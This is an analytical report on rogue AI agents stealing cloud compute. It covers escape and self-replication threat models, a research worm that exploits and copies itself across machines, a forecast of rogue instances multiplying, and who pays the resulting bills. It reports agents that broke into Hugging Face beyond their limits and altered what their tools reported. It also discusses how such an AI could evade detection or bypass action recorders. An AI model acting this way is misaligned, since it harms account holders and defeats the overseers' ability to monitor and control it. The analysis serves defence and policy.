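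Others in the debate replied that an AI could probably get money through crime, but that its compute purchases would be easier to stop. They also thought the agents would be easier to find the more work they did. One argued that any world able to slow down the AI companies could also cut off rogue agents. A defender of the original worry answered that rogue agents might still make a slowdown, say, 20% less likely to work, because a rogue AI, unlike a company, has no employees or offices.

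The two sides were closer than they sound. Wijk agreed that the agents' scale could be limited, and said he would be surprised if they could compete with companies that had many more GPUs. He did not claim that they could get 5% of the world's GPUs, and thought governments could shut them out of most of the supply, especially as manufacturers handled new chips more carefully. He claimed only that such agents would be hard to get rid of completely. METR's word "large" covers a wide range of sizes, and much of the disagreement may be about which size is meant.

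A rogue AI could get more compute by stealing money and renting GPUs than by hijacking machines. At $3.50 an hour per GPU, the $24 million that Smominru's operators stole from people's wallets would rent about 780 GPUs for a year, more than the middle estimate. No victim would be trying to delete the rented machines, so shutting them down would depend on the provider noticing that its customer was not a person.

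The most specific newer forecast is a scenario by Ånestrand (2025), in *AI 2027*, in which people release capable open-weight models in mid-2026, some on purpose and some through carelessness. The number of rogue instances reaches about 100,000 by November 2026, a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Most of them earn money, legally or illegally, and spend it on more compute. Cloud providers' identity checks and governments' monitoring of compute slow them down but don't stop them.

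If each copy of the model served ten agents, 100,000 agents using a trillion-parameter model would need 80,000 GPUs, four times the high estimate for theft. With a model that fits on one GPU, they would need 10,000. November 2026 has passed, and neither Alibaba nor OpenAI has reported an agent running itself on machines it had taken. The scenario's timing appears to have been wrong, although an agent that paid its bills would be hard to detect.

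### Where the mining precedent might break

Ten of the 2,235 cryptojacking campaigns with known payments mined more than half the Monero, which suggests that a few operators would hold most of the stolen compute. Those gangs succeeded because they had unusual skill and patience, or started early. A model's skill is easy to copy. If one open-weight model learned to hold on to machines as well as the best gangs did, anyone who downloaded it could do the same, and the typical theft might become closer in size to the largest. Starting early might still matter, because the first AIs to look for badly protected GPUs would have the most to choose from.

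Rival cryptojackers fought over hijacked servers, and competition for GPUs would probably be worse. Two miners can share a processor, but one large model can fill a GPU's memory, so a second intruder would have to remove the first or leave. Copies of the same AI might share machines instead, much as the agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their work.

Mining malware also survived for years, mostly because ignoring it cost victims little. The miner in Trend Micro's test added $110 a month to the bill, while one stolen GPU at $84 a day would add about $2,500 a month. Owners are more likely to notice that, unless the AI uses GPUs that were already running and mostly idle. An AI might therefore last longest on existing clusters that nobody watches closely, rather than on machines it orders itself.

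Illegal mining also stayed small compared with legitimate mining, at roughly 2% to 5% of Monero by 2018 estimates. This is probably the least reliable comparison, because Monero's designers kept ordinary processors useful for mining. Large AI models are more like bitcoin, since they need hardware that few people own and a small number of companies rent out, while models that fit on a gaming graphics card are more like Monero. If small models keep improving, more machines will be worth hijacking, even if the largest models never run on them.

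When other people add machines, a miner earns less from each stolen GPU, but an AI's agents can do just as much work on it. The agents might still achieve less, because defenders and competitors with far more compute would be running better models. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's recent chips, which are much faster than the stolen GPUs in the middle estimate and eight times as numerous. A thief with the number of GPUs in that estimate could run hundreds of agents but would be very unlikely to train a model as good as the ones companies were building.

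One patch could stop the leaked tool that worms like WannaMine used, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built writes its own attack for each machine, so a patch closes only one way in. They tested it in 15 week-long runs on a network of 33 machines, which they had set up with common security flaws. On average, it took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. (The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 is 70% of 33. It is 73.8% of the 31.3 flaws that the worm identified.) The worm also exploited three flaws published after its model's training ended, by reading public warnings about them.

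The test has limits, since the researchers had planted the flaws and gave the worm no means of hiding. But the model fitted on a single GPU, and models that anyone can download are gaining similar skills. Tom's Hardware reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 82% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and GLM-5.3-Flash scored 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, because they declined tasks. Mistral says its model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests, but Air and colleagues point out that anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

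Better attackers would take over more accounts per day, and they could hold each one for longer by finding a new way in whenever the owner shut them out. Defenders can use the same skill. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and patch flaws before an attacker arrives, and the EU's cybersecurity agency is already working with Mistral's model. But the old worms kept infecting machines for years after owners could have installed the patch, so finding flaws was never the main problem.

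## Who would pay for compute that a rogue AI steals?

The bill for stolen computing usually goes to the owner of the machine or account, and thieves have seldom paid any of it back. The provider bears the cost when nobody pays the bill, as with the fraudster Ho Jun Jia's Amazon account, or when the computing was free credit, as with the credits stolen from METR.

An AI that stole compute for itself would leave the same kind of bill, with nobody to arrest.

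### What the contracts say

Cloud contracts put the cost on the account holder. AWS (2026) makes customers "responsible for all activities that occur under your account", including those they did not authorise, unless Amazon caused them by breaching the agreement. Google Cloud holds customers responsible for the security of their passwords and API keys and for "any use" of the account. Their payment obligations are non-cancellable unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers (2026) uses almost the same wording as Amazon's.

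None of these clauses depends on who was using the account, so a customer would owe the same amount whether a person or an AI stole the key.

Amazon also caps what either side can owe the other at the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months, but the cap doesn't apply to the customer's fees. A customer that normally spends $180 a month could recover at most about $2,160 for a mistake by Amazon.

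If a rogue AI used a stolen account to break into other companies, the account holder could face legal costs as well as the bill. When somebody sues Amazon over activity in a customer's account, the customer has to defend Amazon and cover its losses, without a limit. The contract's wording is broad, though a court might decide that it doesn't cover a hijacker's activity.

These clauses follow a rule that providers call shared responsibility. The provider protects its buildings, hardware and software, and the customer protects its keys, passwords and settings. This division makes sense when the failure is in something the customer controls. For example, only the customer knows who should have a key.

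Making customers pay for stolen compute works badly when the provider changes what a key can do. Developers had long put Google keys for services such as Maps in public web pages, and TechRadar's *'$15K bill destroyed a solo developer’s startup'* notes that Google's guidance told them to. If somebody later switched on Gemini in the same project, the public key could run AI models too. According to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup*, researchers at the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 active public keys that worked on Gemini. Truffle Security says that Google announced a design change four months after the company disclosed the problem, effective 19 June 2026.

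### Who got a refund?

Neither Amazon's nor Google's payment terms guarantee a refund for unauthorized use. Google's terms cover only billing errors that Google caused, which it corrects with credit rather than cash. Amazon may choose not to bill for use after it has suspended an account. Any further refund or credit is up to the company.

The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a developer named Danan who saw another $5,000 appear on his bill in the five minutes he spent looking for the cause. He said he had set spending caps. Google charged his credit card $10,138, almost all of it for generating video and images, which his product doesn't do. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund. After the article was published, Google reimbursed him and another customer named in it.

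A small Mexican company received a bill for $82,314 after somebody stole its Gemini key. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that Google cited shared responsibility and had offered no reduction at the time of the report. The developers feared that paying even a third of the bill could make them insolvent, and they filed a complaint with the FBI. The outcome of the dispute isn't public.

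Other customers have posted their cases on Google's developer forum, where nobody has checked their accounts:

- In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of a Brazilian family with a small tyre shop describes a $14,000 bill. An automated warning came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear.
- *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases* (2026) comes from a Swedish health company that had five support cases open after 20 days and no resolution. It was also starting an insurance claim.
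- In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, the customer had waited more than two months for a decision about a key it created for Google Maps in 2018.

These cases suggest that publicity helps customers get refunds, though two reimbursements are very little evidence. The cases probably overstate how often Google refuses, because customers who get a quick refund have no reason to complain in public. Without figures from the providers, outsiders can't work out what share of the charges for stolen use the providers forgive.

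Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) says this kind of theft has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Truffle Security reports one developer's claim of a $1 million bill but did not verify it.

### Dividing a bill of $100,000

Suppose a thief uses $100,000 of computing at list price. The effect on the provider is:

provider's gain or loss = money collected − cost of running the stolen work − profit on sales it turned away

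This example assumes that running the work costs the provider $20,000 in electricity, wear and other extra expenses, though the real figure would vary with the service. A provider with no spare capacity also loses $80,000 of profit from a customer who would have paid $100,000.

| Outcome, compared with no theft | Account holder | Provider with idle machines | Provider with no spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
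| Customer pays the bill | −$100,000 | +$80,000 | $0 |
| Provider forgives the bill | $0 | −$20,000 | −$100,000 |
| Customer pays, thief repays all of it | $0 | +$80,000 | $0 |
| Customer pays, thief repays a tenth | −$90,000 | +$80,000 | $0 |
| Free credit that would have gone unused | $0 | −$20,000 | −$100,000 |
| Free credit the customer needed | −$100,000 of credit | $0 | $0 |

A provider with idle machines earns more when a thief runs up a customer's bill and the customer pays it than when there is no theft. It can also afford to give refunds, because a $100,000 refund costs it only $20,000. Refunds cost more when capacity is scarce, and the GPUs that an AI would want are more likely to be scarce than ordinary processors. A refund may also cost more if the provider is reselling another company's model, since it might still owe that company its share.

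These sums change if the customer can't pay the full bill. If a small company went bankrupt after paying $30,000, a provider with idle machines would still be $10,000 ahead, while one with no spare capacity would be $70,000 behind.

The least likely outcome is that the thief repays everything. Ho had repaid nothing by the time he was sentenced, and a court made Parks forfeit only a fraction of what the computing he stole was worth.

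METR's stolen credits fit the fifth row best, because METR had no budget that could run out. A start-up with a fixed grant of credits would be in the last row. It would get no bill but would lose computing it was counting on. The provider would be no worse off, because it had already agreed to supply that much for free.

### Whom could the victim sue?

An AI isn't a legal person, so no court can convict it or order it to repay anything. Unless the provider forgives the bill, the account holder would have to recover the money from whoever built the AI, set it running or released its weights.

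A victim trying to recover the loss from someone else would usually sue for negligence, and would have to prove that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the loss. American and English courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, as an unexpected cloud bill is. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets victims sue, but it is aimed at people who break in intentionally and rules out claims over negligently designed software.

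Newer laws help victims only a little. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to prove the rest of the case. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software as a product, but they apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They compensate individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they would not cover a company's cloud bill. They also exempt free open-source software supplied outside a business.

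In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective AI systems.

We can only guess how courts would apply any of this to compute stolen by an AI. The rest of this part is inference from the general rules.

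**The developer** is easiest to sue when it was running the agent itself, as OpenAI was when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI admitted what had happened and had the records. If an AI had copied its own weights and escaped, the victim could argue that the developer's security was careless, but the developer would hold most of the evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit their liability to customers to 12 months of fees. Those limits shouldn't bind victims who were never customers, but they would also have no contract to rely on.

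**The operator** is the person or company that set the agent running and chose its instructions, tools and passwords. It is probably the party most exposed to a negligence claim, especially if it ignored earlier warnings. Cloud contracts are also making customers more responsible for their agents. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, an automated summary, in October 2026 Google extended to customers' AI agents both its ban on uses such as unapproved mining and the customer's duty to cover Google's losses from breaches. But the operator might be a hobbyist with no money, and an operator who lost control months earlier might be hard to connect to the theft.

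Whoever released the model's weights would be the hardest to hold liable. Thousands of people may have copied the model, and one of them may have trained it to stop refusing harmful requests. The releaser would argue that this person caused the loss. That argument would be weaker if the releaser's own tests had shown that the model could break into servers and copy itself, because the harm would then have been easier to foresee.

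All of these claims fail if nobody can tell which AI was responsible. A hijacked account may show little more than a valid key and some unfamiliar internet addresses. An AI that sold nothing might not even leave bank records like those that helped the police find Ho.

### Can insurance fill the gap?

Some proposals would set money aside before an agent does any damage. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that the company offering an agent make specific promises about its behaviour and back each promise with a deposit. A promise has to be something a program can check, such as "this agent will email only these people". The scheme then works as follows:

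1. The company locks its deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money according to fixed rules.
2. Software records each action the agent takes with its tools. It regularly publishes a fingerprint of the records, so that anyone can detect later changes.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts down a smaller sum, which the user loses if the claim is false.
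4. An independent verifier compares the records with the promise. If the agent broke it, or the company can't produce matching records within three days, the contract pays the user.

In their example, a deposit of one Ether with a payout of 0.1 Ether would cover ten claims.

The researchers tested the checking method on 709 recorded runs in which an agent had broken a rule, drawn from three standard tests. It caught 451 of them (63.6%) and raised a false alarm in 20 of the 298 runs with no violation.

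The average combines very different results. On a test that tricks agents into obeying an attacker, the system caught 93% of the violations. On a customer service simulation, it caught 18%, mostly because the agents recorded customers' permissions only in conversation. When the researchers made the agents record permissions in a fixed format, the system caught 60%.

The bigger problem for stolen compute is that the scheme compensates registered users of the agent, and the owner of a hijacked cloud account usually wouldn't be one. The payout is also a fixed sum that may not match the loss. The scheme could in principle be extended to people who aren't registered users, but they would first have to find out whose agent stole their compute.

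The scheme also assumes that the agent can't bypass the recording software, though Hua and colleagues cite the agents in the Hugging Face attack that altered what their tools reported. A copy of an AI running on stolen machines would have no reason to keep the recorder, so the insurance would only cover agents that misbehave without escaping. A dishonest company could also make its own agent break a promise, then reclaim the deposit before its customers could claim it.

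Ordinary insurance might pay the account holder, as the Swedish company was hoping, without anyone having to identify the AI. The cost would then fall on the insurer and, through premiums, on its other customers. Insurers would also want to exclude losses that many customers could suffer at once, such as those from a fast-spreading AI.

Governments could tax AI developers or cloud companies to finance a fund that pays victims when nobody can find the culprit. The United States has a similar fund for oil spills, financed by a tax on oil. Such a fund would spare victims a lawsuit, but careful and careless developers would pay the same tax unless the rate depended on their safety record.

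### Who has a reason to prevent the theft?

Each rule about who pays for stolen compute gives the party that pays a reason to prevent theft, but leaves others with less reason to do so. None of these rules deters the AI, because it would lose nothing from a fine.

A customer that has to pay for stolen compute has a strong reason to protect its keys, but it often can't see the theft in time. The tyre shop, for example, waited ten hours for billing data. The provider sees every request as it arrives, but on the figures above it loses nothing when the customer pays, and may profit. Bad publicity and unpaid bills still give it some reason to act. According to *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* (2026), Google's own systems detected one of the April thefts and warned the customer.

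If the provider has to forgive the bill, it has more reason to build spending limits that stop the theft automatically. American law similarly limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to spot fraud. But customers might become careless, or run up a bill themselves and blame a thief.

A compromise would cap what customers pay for unauthorised use at, say, three times their normal monthly bill. The Mexican company would then have owed $540, and Google would have borne the remaining $81,774 at list price, giving it a reason to stop the theft sooner. Honest customers whose use was growing quickly would have to ask for a higher limit, but that is a fairly small nuisance.

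Making developers liable would give them a reason to guard their weights and watch their agents. How strong a reason would depend on how often victims could identify the AI. If only one victim in ten could, a developer would expect to pay about $10,000 for every $100,000 stolen. Liability for releasing weights could affect only whether developers release them, and it could discourage small research groups more than large companies that can afford lawyers.

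Under today's contracts, the account holder pays unless the provider waives the charges, and small customers are the most likely to be left with the bill. Few of them have staff watching for unusual use, and their normal spending is so low that one night's theft can cost more than they earn in a year. Google's terms require customers who pay by card to pay as soon as they are charged, so they have to seek a refund, while those who pay by invoice can dispute a charge before it is due. Separately signed contracts override Google's public terms, and large customers are probably better able to negotiate them. A small customer that can't pay Amazon may also lose its data, because Amazon lets customers retrieve data from a closed account only after they have paid.

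An AI that needed GPUs would probably target larger accounts, because new and small ones often have low quotas. Large companies could therefore receive the largest bills, but they are better able to notice the theft, contest the charge and absorb the loss. An AI that needed only access to a hosted model could use many small customers' API keys, taking a little from each. Many of those customers would probably pay an extra few hundred dollars rather than open a support case or sue.
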